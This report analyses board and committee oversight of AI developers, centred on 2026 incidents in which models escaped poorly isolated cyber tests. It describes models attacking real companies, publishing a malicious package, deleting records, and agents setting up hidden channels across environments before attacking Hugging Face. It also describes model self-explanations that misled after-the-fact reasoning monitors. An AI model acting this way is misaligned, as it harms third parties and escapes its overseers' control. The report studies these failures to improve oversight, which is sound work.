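The audit committee also handles dealings among Musk's companies. It must set policies for approving "related person transactions" and review them. Under federal rules, these are broadly deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director, executive, large shareholder or close relative has a material interest. The charter doesn't specify who gives final approval. In one set of such deals, according to Business Reporter, companies tied to xAI signed three leases for AI infrastructure, worth about $20.2 billion in total, with Valor Equity Partners, whose founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director. SpaceX or its affiliates guaranteed all three. Randy Glein, the expected chair of the audit committee, attended SpaceX's board meetings as an observer for more than 16 years before becoming a director in February 2026. He presumably knows the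 company well, but he has also long worked alongside the people whose deals the committee reviews.

Some of these dealings affect safety as well as being expensive. SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, are developing Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to do office work and eventually run whole business processes. A committee that checks only whether Tesla pays a fair price could fail to ask whether Tesla gets a new Grok model before anyone has tested it. But the same directors are responsible for both AI risk and related-party deals, so they are well placed to consider them together. The prospectus acknowledges that conflicts could arise between SpaceX and Musk's other businesses, and Musk remains free to compete with SpaceX, according to The Verge Today.

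Staff losses after a merger are another danger. If the only engineer who understands an old security problem leaves, the new board may never hear of it. Investors have raised staff departures as an accounting concern. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, they complained in a letter that SpaceX hadn't discussed whether to reduce the stated value of xAI's assets after departures and a remark by Musk about the need to rebuild.

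### When a developer buys its tester

An AI developer might buy a firm that looks for security flaws in its own models and those of three competitors. The firm's staff may then do better work for the developer, because they can see its code and test its models earlier. But they can no longer give the developer's board an independent opinion, because the developer sets their budget and pay, and the executive whose launch depends on their results may now be their boss.

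The other three developers also have a problem, because a competitor now owns the tester that knows the flaws in their models. They will probably take their work elsewhere, which would leave the firm even more dependent on its owner. Separate computer systems and strict confidentiality rules could reduce the risk, but the developers would have to trust the owner to enforce them.

Under Delaware law, the purchase could make it easier for the buyer's directors to rely on the tester, because the extra conditions for relying on outside experts no longer apply if the tester's staff become employees. But the staff would also lose their independence, so a sensible board would treat them as an internal team, have their leader report directly to its safety committee, and hire a different outside firm to test the most dangerous abilities.

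### Integration or autonomy

There are good safety reasons to integrate an acquired company quickly. A large group usually has more security specialists and can watch for intruders around the clock. DeepMind Health's breast-scan project used Google's cloud, even though the company's website promised that patients' data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The reviewers wanted a clearer explanation of the promise, but they accepted that many large companies use Google's cloud because it is very secure. Leaving a subsidiary alone can also mean that nobody at head office watches it, as happened with AmerisourceBergen's pharmacy.

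Autonomy helps most when the buyer wants to move faster than the acquired company thinks is safe. A unit with its own safety team and the right to refuse a release can resist a launch date set elsewhere in the group. Its team can also tell the parent's board what the group's executives have missed or played down. But autonomy gives little protection against the owner if the owner can withdraw it at any time, as DeepMind's health reviewers discovered.

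A buyer can replace some of the acquired company's safety oversight and keep the rest. It could bring security and incident reporting into the group immediately, but keep the acquired company's release reviews until the group's own are at least as strict. However, having two sets of reviewers can delay a launch, and each may assume that the other has checked something. If the acquired company's reviews were already poor, the buyer should replace them at once.

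### What the buyer's board should find out

Before closing, directors can make the purchase conditional on certain answers or repairs, and after closing they can order their own checks. The table sets out good practice, which goes well beyond what directors need to do to avoid liability.

| Subject | Before closing | After closing |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved incidents | Get a list of misuse, break-ins, failed safety tests and staff complaints, and interview the people who handled them | Search the logs for incidents missing from the list, and ask departing staff what remains unresolved |
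| Security weaknesses | Have an outside firm test the systems and look for intruders already inside | Keep the two networks apart until the buyer's security staff have repeated the search |
| Right to stop a release | Identify who holds it, and whether a contract, charter or separate body protects it | Name one person who can stop a release, and require a report to the board if anyone overrules that person |
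| Group safety rules | Compare the two companies' rules and agree a date for the change | Apply the stricter rule on each subject until that date, and report missed deadlines to the board |

The search for intruders matters because the seller may not know about them. When Marriott bought Starwood, for example, a list of Starwood's known incidents would not have included the ongoing intrusion into its reservation database.

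Before approving a purchase, the board should set a date by which the acquired company must adopt the group's rules. For a small start-up, 90 days after closing might be reasonable, with incident reports going to the group from the first day. A larger developer may need longer. The executive who proposed the purchase will want it to look successful, so someone else should tell the board whether the acquired company has met the deadline. If it hasn't, the board can keep the two companies' networks separate and hold back the acquired company's next model until it complies.

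## What have failures involving contractors shown?

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests that should have had no connection to the internet. The same contractor, Irregular, built the test environment in every case. None of the developers noticed at the time. Three of them apparently learned of the break-ins only because the fourth, Anthropic, searched its own records and told Irregular.

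Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up, in 2023. It has about 35 employees and is one of the few firms that specialise in advanced security tests of AI models, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays reporting by CNBC. Before releasing a model, developers hire Irregular to find out how well the model can attack computer systems. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers switch off some of the usual safeguards for these tests to measure what the model can do, so the main protection for everyone else is the isolation of the test environment.

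### How the break-ins came to light

Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff started reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by July 24. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but the test machines were online. In one incident, a model attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

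Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular also contacted Meta. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* broke that story before Meta had confirmed it, and reported that the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta then said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, CTV News reported.

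Google's case became public last. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July, so Google probably knew for about seven weeks before it confirmed the break-ins.

| Developer | When its models broke in | How it found out | When the public found out |
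|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One case in January 2026, three from April onwards | Its own reviews in July and August | July 30, and September for the January case |
| OpenAI | Not stated in its disclosure | Irregular told it on July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | Not stated in its first announcement | Irregular told it | August 5 |
| Google | May 2026 | Irregular says it told developers in late July | September 18 |

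Anthropic's July search missed the January case, which involved an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Staff found it about seven months later, in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cyber tests, and found no other case of similar severity.

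There is no public record that any of the four boards heard about the break-ins before the public did. In their first disclosures, Anthropic and OpenAI said when they or Irregular had notified other companies, but didn't mention their directors. OpenAI has said that it regularly briefs its Safety and Security Committee on new security controls, but that statement was about the Hugging Face attack.

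Politicians have asked about managers rather than directors. In a letter on August 7, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for a timeline of the incident. She also asked whether Meta's staff had monitored the tests as they ran, and who at Meta may approve tests with reduced safeguards (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She didn't ask when Meta's directors had found out about the incident. Her questions are also good ones for a board to ask.

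### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company and believed that no real organisation used it, but an obscure website did. Because the test environment was online, some models attacked the real website instead of the simulated one.

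Irregular says this was hard to spot. It runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. The models misbehaved in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software is little help, because a model doing exactly what the test asks also looks like an attacker. In November Irregular's chief executive, Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the fix was straightforward and was made on "the same day where everything happened".

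Parts of this account are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Anthropic's first three incidents each used a different fictional scenario, so one badly named company can't explain all three, although an open internet connection can. The repair also can't have come on the day of the first break-in, which was in January. Lahav presumably meant the day someone discovered the problem. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". A board needs to know both how many faults there were and how many organisations were harmed, and Irregular's description covers only the number of faults.

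Irregular was also slow to say who else was involved. On August 7 it declined to tell a reporter whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later explained that it had timed its report so that its customers could make their announcements first. Contractors have good reason to keep their clients' secrets, so a director at one developer can't rely on public information to learn that a contractor has failed another developer.

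### Why nobody checked the connection

Irregular built the environments, but the developers also had a part in the tests. Anthropic wrote the instruction telling its models that they were offline, and it regularly ran the tests when preparing for a release. Its staff could have tried to reach an outside website from a test machine before the first run. Both companies attribute the failure partly to a misunderstanding. Irregular considers some internet access necessary for realistic tests, so an open connection may not have looked strange to its engineers. Anthropic's staff assumed the machines had no connection. Each side could easily have believed that the other had settled the matter.

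In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide security programme that took priority over other work, including research, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the programme missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Directors who heard about the 150 engineers would have had good reason to feel reassured. To find this gap, they would have needed to ask specifically about machines that belonged to someone else.

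The company reviewed some test transcripts, but mostly by running automated checks on a sample afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July search involved a break-in. If reviewers had checked a random tenth of those runs and recognised every break-in they saw, they would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of finding at least one. With a sample of 1,000 runs, the chance would have been about 4%. Testing the internet connection in advance would have taken far less work and been more reliable.

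Live monitoring would have helped too, since the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident that summer, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions on the internet, which AISI had deliberately let them access. AISI's instructions were flawed because they didn't explain how the models could use the internet. But its security monitoring noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the evaluation began, rather than several months later. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

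### Four customers of one small firm

A shared contractor can spread one mistake to several developers, but it can also help warn them. After Anthropic contacted Irregular, OpenAI heard about its own case within two days, which probably wouldn't have happened if the two had used unconnected testing firms.

This benefit depends on the customers checking the contractor's work. Suppose four developers share a contractor, and each independently has a 30% chance of noticing a fault in its test environment. The chance that at least one notices is about 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). But if each developer checks less carefully because three other large companies use the same firm, and its chance of noticing falls to 5%, the chance that at least one notices falls to about 19%. A contractor's list of famous clients may therefore be weaker evidence of quality than it appears.

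Changing contractors is difficult because there are so few specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would continue working with Irregular. Their decision is defensible, since a new firm would have to learn the work from the beginning and could make the same mistake. But Irregular knows its customers have few alternatives, so it is under less pressure to satisfy a demanding customer.

Developers may add to the problem by letting the executive who needs results in two or three days to keep to a launch date also judge the contractor's work. To that executive, a firm that delivers on time and causes no trouble looks excellent, while a separate check of the test environment takes time and might delay the launch. People who don't have to meet such a schedule are best placed to question it. None of the developers' disclosures shows that an executive knowingly accepted poor work from Irregular,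 but Lahav's remark about time pressure suggests that the schedule played some part.

### A mistake in the set-up, or in the model?

Constantin argues that the incidents are about managing suppliers rather than what AI models can do, because they came from one misconfigured environment and were not four separate escapes. Anthropic took much the same view in July, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends). It thought the models had arguably had good reason to believe they were in a simulation.

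In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The model that published the malicious package, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

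The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention that possibility but was about as willing to go ahead. It abandoned its original plan only when told outright that it was dealing with the public internet. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic acknowledges that simulations may not predict real-world behaviour very well, but these results make it hard to blame the contractor alone.

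Some of the reported details of the damage also changed. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. The September account adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, and it issued its first report quickly because it wanted to warn people. But a board that had closed the matter in July would have missed a problem with the company's own model after fixing the one with a supplier. Executives understandably prefer explanations that involve a contractor's settings, because settings are easy to fix and don't cast doubt on the product.

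### Breaches at other suppliers

Suppliers that aren't involved in testing can fail too. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that an attacker had taken data, including customers' names and email addresses, from Mixpanel, a company that analysed the use of OpenAI's website for software developers. Mixpanel had discovered the intrusion on November 9, but OpenAI didn't receive a copy of the affected data until November 25. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel. The breach was much less serious than the break-ins during Irregular's tests because it didn't expose any models, but OpenAI again depended on an outside firm to tell it what had happened.

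Two incidents reported in 2026 came closer to the models: a breach at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, and unauthorised access to Claude Mythos through a vendor. Such access can be dangerous even if nobody steals the model, because some of Anthropic's partners use versions with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5, for example, runs without the filters that block cyberattacks in the company's general products. In August Anthropic said it was still developing security practices for partners with access to that model.

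### What the developers changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. By August 31 it had resumed both. It had also built an automated monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the test and alerts a person. Before resuming the external evaluations, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

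- Tests run without internet access by default, and someone verifies this before each evaluation.
- The tester confirms that the task is solvable, since models often look for a way out when it isn't.
- The instructions state which systems the model may attack, and forbid it to use the internet instead of merely telling it that there is no connection.
- A monitor follows the model's actions as they happen and ends any run that goes beyond the permitted targets.

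These practices address the causes of the Irregular incidents fairly directly. The first is the weakest, because Anthropic doesn't specify who must verify the connection. If the contractor verifies it and only reports the result, Anthropic will again depend on the contractor's word. Anthropic has promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors, which could include checking the connection itself.

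Anthropic tried its new monitors on the earlier incidents, and those that run during a test reliably caught the behaviour. But some that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's explanations led them to judge that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information with it. This is much more access than most outside reviewers get. The investigation could give Anthropic's directors a source of information besides the managers who bought the tests.

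Irregular disabled the faulty test and says it is reviewing more of the models' actions by hand. It has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security, and plans to recheck fictional names before each run in case a real organisation has started using one. OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, approves internet access and learns of incidents. It had reason to review how it learns of incidents, because AISI found the unauthorised activity in its tests on July 28 but didn't tell OpenAI until August 3.

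## How far do the developers' present safety committees reach?

The directors who oversee safety at OpenAI and Anthropic can influence an independent firm only through their own company. They can make their company stop using a contractor or withhold a model from a partner, but they can't give the contractor or partner orders. On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the clearer power to stop a release, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a better right to outside evidence. There is little public evidence that either body learns promptly of problems that start during testing.

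### Which companies OpenAI's committee covers

The SSC's powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and from terms that two states set before OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), whose office supervises charities in the state. Delaware's attorney general, who represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, secured very similar terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

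Both sets of terms let the SSC oversee safety and security practices at OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", but only "with respect to model development and deployment". The memorandum defines neither phrase. "Controlled" must cover companies whose directors OpenAI can choose, as well as those it majority-owns, because the Foundation held only about a quarter of OpenAI Group after the restructuring, and the Group is the main company the committee exists to oversee.

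On that reading, the SSC covers an ordinary subsidiary. If a foreign sales subsidiary gave a customer a model with its filters switched off, that would be deployment by a controlled affiliate, and the committee could order the subsidiary to stop. A company that OpenAI buys would come under the committee's authority when the purchase closes.

A company in which OpenAI holds a minority stake would normally be outside the SSC's authority. If OpenAI doesn't control Merge Labs, the brain-interface company it invested in, the SSC can't direct that company's safety practices. It can still review a decision to give Merge Labs early access to an OpenAI model, because OpenAI would be making that decision. Similarly, under its present terms, the SSC couldn't have ordered Microsoft to end its GPT-4 test in India, but it could have told OpenAI not to share further models until the review was complete.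 The OpenAI Startup Fund, which Altman legally owned until 2024, might also have been outside the SSC's authority.

A data-centre venture is harder to classify. Suppose OpenAI and two investors own a company that builds and runs data centres. If OpenAI appoints most of its directors, the company is probably a controlled affiliate. Its protection of model weights would clearly be relevant to model development, but its loans and electricity contracts would have little to do with it. If the investors control the venture, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can review only OpenAI's choice to store its weights there.

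A testing contractor such as Irregular is not an affiliate, so the SSC has no direct authority over its engineers. But how OpenAI chooses testers and checks their work is one of its own safety practices. The committee could require OpenAI's staff to check the internet connection before every outside test, and forbid them to send models to a firm that refused the check.

OpenAI may read its obligations more narrowly. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition of advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, points out that the company has never publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter.

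### What OpenAI's committee can stop

The SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The Group's charter also requires its directors to consider only the mission on these subjects, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance the two.

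Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, gave the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. He testified that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data before a final review had held up releases on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony suggests that the committee does more than approve what executives send it, though he didn't say which models it delayed or for how long. Holding back a major product for three months would test the committee's authority more than a delay of a few days, which a company can easily accept.

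Kolter's answers also show that the SSC has a regular opportunity to ask questions before a release. But a model can do harm much earlier, while engineers are training it, testing it or using it inside the company. The memorandum's reference to "mitigation measures" seems broad enough to include ending a dangerous test. However, halting a release is the most drastic step it names, so the Group's lawyers could argue that stopping a training run exceeds the committee's authority. The terms of the approval right might settle the question, but the contract is not public.

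OpenAI's internal rules don't help much. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for judging whether models are safe to release, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). As of September 2026, the framework still dated from April 2025, according to Not For Private Gain, so it predated the restructuring and didn't reflect the SSC's agreed power to halt a release. An engineer who followed it might not know when to bring a problem to the committee.

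Three other important documents are unpublished: the 2024 resolution, the contract containing the approval right, and the agreement under which the Group provides the Foundation with staff and services. The California Attorney General is entitled to a copy of the approval contract and to advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, so the state can check more than the public can. However, the memorandum provides for twice-yearly meetings between the state and the Foundation board's mission and strategy committee, but none with the SSC.

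OpenAI Group must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. It had not published one when the Not For Private Gain coalition reviewed its compliance in September 2026, but the first anniversary of the restructuring wasn't until October 28. The coalition wants the report to explain when the SSC learned of incidents and what it did about them. The memorandum doesn't require that much detail, so OpenAI could probably comply with a report about medical research and charitable grants that barely mentioned the committee.

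### What the committee hears, and who helps it

Kolter's right to observe the Group's board also covers its committees. He is entitled to everything the Group's directors regularly receive, and to anything else they receive about safety and security. But if an executive hasn't told the directors about a contractor's mistake, this part of the memorandum doesn't entitle Kolter to hear about it.

The Group must give the Foundation the staff, models and research that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could therefore also find out by asking the Foundation's board to obtain an engineer and access to the incident logs, and the Group would have few grounds to refuse.

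There is no sign that the Foundation has used this right to support the SSC. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the Group, although it had hired people to run its grants. The committee's members are all part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is a strange description of a body whose committee can halt a release, though he was answering a question about safety research.

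The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. This overstates the memorandum, which obliges the Group to provide what the Foundation reasonably requires and never mentions staff for the SSC. The Foundation's board could provide the staff itself. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so it could easily afford a few investigators. Hiring them directly would be better than borrowing them from the Group, because a borrowed engineer would eventually go back to work for the managers under examination.

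Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 gave the committee more expertise. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on making models behave as intended, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He is also an adviser at the US government's centre for testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. Like Kolter, he attends meetings of the Group's board as a non-voting observer.

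Christiano is unlikely to assume that all is well. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. In his statement on joining, he said that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that the rest of the world should judge developers by behaviour it can verify. But he is one member of a part-time committee and, though well informed, needs others to bring him the evidence.

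Christiano's appointment probably also met the states' deadline for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, about six weeks early. Delaware's terms call for two such directors, and the Foundation now has them. California's wording differs slightly, calling for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to the SSC's chair. If "current" meant someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025, OpenAI would have had to move an existing director off the Group's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company, accepts that Christiano's appointment was enough. His appointment leaves nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards.

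### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping from a security test. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. They stole credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

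Not For Private Gain pieced together what staff knew from OpenAI's technical report, a conference talk and press reports:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Used an improvised message board to communicate between separate test environments | One team noticed in May but didn't understand what it meant |
| June 27 | Behaved suspiciously during the evaluation | Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
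| July 4 | Crashed an internal server | Staff rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board |
| July 7 | Found another way to communicate | The company resumed its cyber evaluations |
| Weekend of July 11 | Attacked Hugging Face | The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations |
| July 16 to 21 | None reported | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI then discovered its models were responsible and said so publicly |

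Staff therefore could have warned the SSC on at least three occasions before the attack: when they noticed the message board, when they traced the suspicious activity, and when the server crashed. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether they did. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but it has not said what the committee had heard by June 27 or July 7.

If nobody told the SSC, its power to halt a release was no help, because OpenAI hadn't released the models and no final review was due. If someone did tell it, the committee either agreed that the tests could continue or failed to stop them, and it is now overseeing an investigation into events that include its own decisions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation in August, but it examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Finding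 out what the directors knew would need a separate inquiry, preferably by someone who doesn't report to them.

Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, though this is easier to say in hindsight. A few odd messages in May may have looked like another small fault in a large research system, and it would be unreasonable to send every such fault to a committee of part-time directors. The decision on June 27 is harder to defend, because by then responders had connected suspicious behaviour to a particular test of models' ability to attack computers. One employee later said that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

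A simple reporting rule would have removed much of the uncertainty. For example, OpenAI could require staff to tell the SSC's chair within a day whenever a model gets outside its test environment, even if the responders think the matter is under control. Kolter could then have asked why the tests were continuing. The California attorney general's office is investigating the incident, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, and may establish whether anyone told him.

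### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust chooses directors and advises them, but it doesn't review each model. When Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, it expected the trustees to stay out of day-to-day decisions and focus on extreme events and long-range issues. Anthropic must notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. A large acquisition might qualify, but a contract with a 35-person testing firm almost certainly wouldn't.

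The Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker. The co-founders control the election of the other three through a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* To stop a release that management wanted, the trustees would have to persuade a majority of the directors or replace those who disagreed.

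That majority is narrow. If one director chosen by the Trust sides with the other three, management wins by four votes to three. One of the Trust's seats also needs additional approval, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Without that approval, the Trust could fill only three seats by itself. A company can also release a model in an afternoon, while the Trust would need time to find new directors even if it were willing to replace the current ones.

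The original design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the latest terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. That could be useful if the trustees behaved badly, but the founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the Trust's directors are supposed to oversee, and many employees own shares that would lose value if a launch failed.

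Outside shareholders will rarely be able to enforce the Trust's terms. Sharma explains that they must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before they sue and throughout the case. Anthropic's expected valuation was $1.5 trillion, according to a Reuters report published by The Standard, so such a stake could cost as much as $150 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' special share have separate rights of enforcement, so in practice insiders will decide whether to enforce the terms.

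The trustees have no financial stake, so they have less reason to hurry a launch than almost anyone else involved. They choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Christiano was one of the original five, but the trustees appointed since include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced that January, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz says the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That seems fair, and it means the trustees depend heavily on experts.

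Since April 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has required the company to brief the Trust regularly. It also lets the Trust request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewer (Anthropic, 2026). The right to approve reviewers is more valuable than the briefings, because an executive decides what goes into a briefing, while a reviewer with good access can find what the executive missed. However, a reviewer who starts from a risk report may not look at a contractor that the report leaves out.

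### Anthropic's board and its safety committee

Sharma says the two-member safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board helps oversee the safety and security of models. Sharma also says that a specialist team at the company analyses before each release whether the model could help attackers. The results may lead Anthropic to delay a release or restrict access.

Anthropic's filing is less clear about who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement that management leave such decisions to the board. Even without one, the board can overrule management under Delaware law, since executives work under its direction. But a director has to learn about the problem and then persuade colleagues to act before the launch.

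Anthropic's directors also have a looser legal duty than OpenAI Group's, because the ordinary balancing rule for public benefit corporations applies to them. The opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) mention no general exception for safety. In a close case, an Anthropic director is allowed to weigh the cost of a delay, while an OpenAI Group director is supposed to ignore it. It is hard to know how much difference this makes, because a director can usually find some way that releasing a profitable model helps the mission.

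The Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee. Reuters reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The Trust still selects its own directors. But at most listed companies, executives don't sit on the committee that nominates the people who will oversee them.

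A committee's authority also depends on whether the company can afford to follow its decisions. Sharma suggests that, before the board approves a launch, the finance chief should model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills and customer obligations that would continue. Directors who have seen that calculation are less likely to panic when a safety team asks for three more months. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand, though the payments are spread over time and the company's revenue is growing.

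### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the Anthropic executive who matters most for this kind of oversight. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping the post permanently filled. Earlier versions also had the officer review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

That review was sensible because it gave someone outside the sales team a reason to read the contract. But an officer who approves a contract doesn't learn from it what the partner later does. A small testing contract may not count as "major", even though the tester may use a version of the model with fewer safeguards than any customer gets. And if the board relies on the officer to catch bad contracts, it again depends on one executive for information.

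The officer now applies a more flexible policy. The first version committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). The July 2026 version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)). Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should. The change leaves more to the judgement of the people who apply the policy, so it matters more who checks them.

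The policy recommends that, once AI can automate much of AI research, the industry have limits that employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", would find hard to evade. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes keeping central logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for threats. The logs would help with outside testers only if they included activity on the testers' machines, where the 2026 break-ins began.

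The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on risk reports together. But according to Sharma, the board and the Trust must both approve a report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create. This check is useful because a company under commercial pressure may find that argument tempting. However, the two executives largely control how they justify a release. If they argue that the model is safe in itself, they don't need the extra approval, even if the argument is weak.

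The board and the Trust see the reviewers' comments, so they can check the officer's judgement afterwards. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic widened the reporting channels and added a way to make informal inquiries. These are useful checks on the officer, provided a complaint about the officer can reach the directors without going through the officer's own staff.

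Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) lists a text dated August 14. A director who relies on the officer to review contracts should confirm that the version in force still requires that review, and ask for a list of the contracts the officer has reviewed. The list should also name the outside firms that have access to unreleased models but whose contracts the officer hasn't seen.

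### Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft develop AI inside much larger businesses. Their boards have full authority over their AI units, but directors must also follow advertising, cloud computing and many other subjects. In 2024 Alphabet's shareholders voted down a proposal to add AI oversight to the charter of its audit and compliance committee. Microsoft has assigned responsible AI to a committee that also handles environmental, social and public policy matters. Such a committee can ask good questions about a testing contractor, but its other work may leave no time for them.

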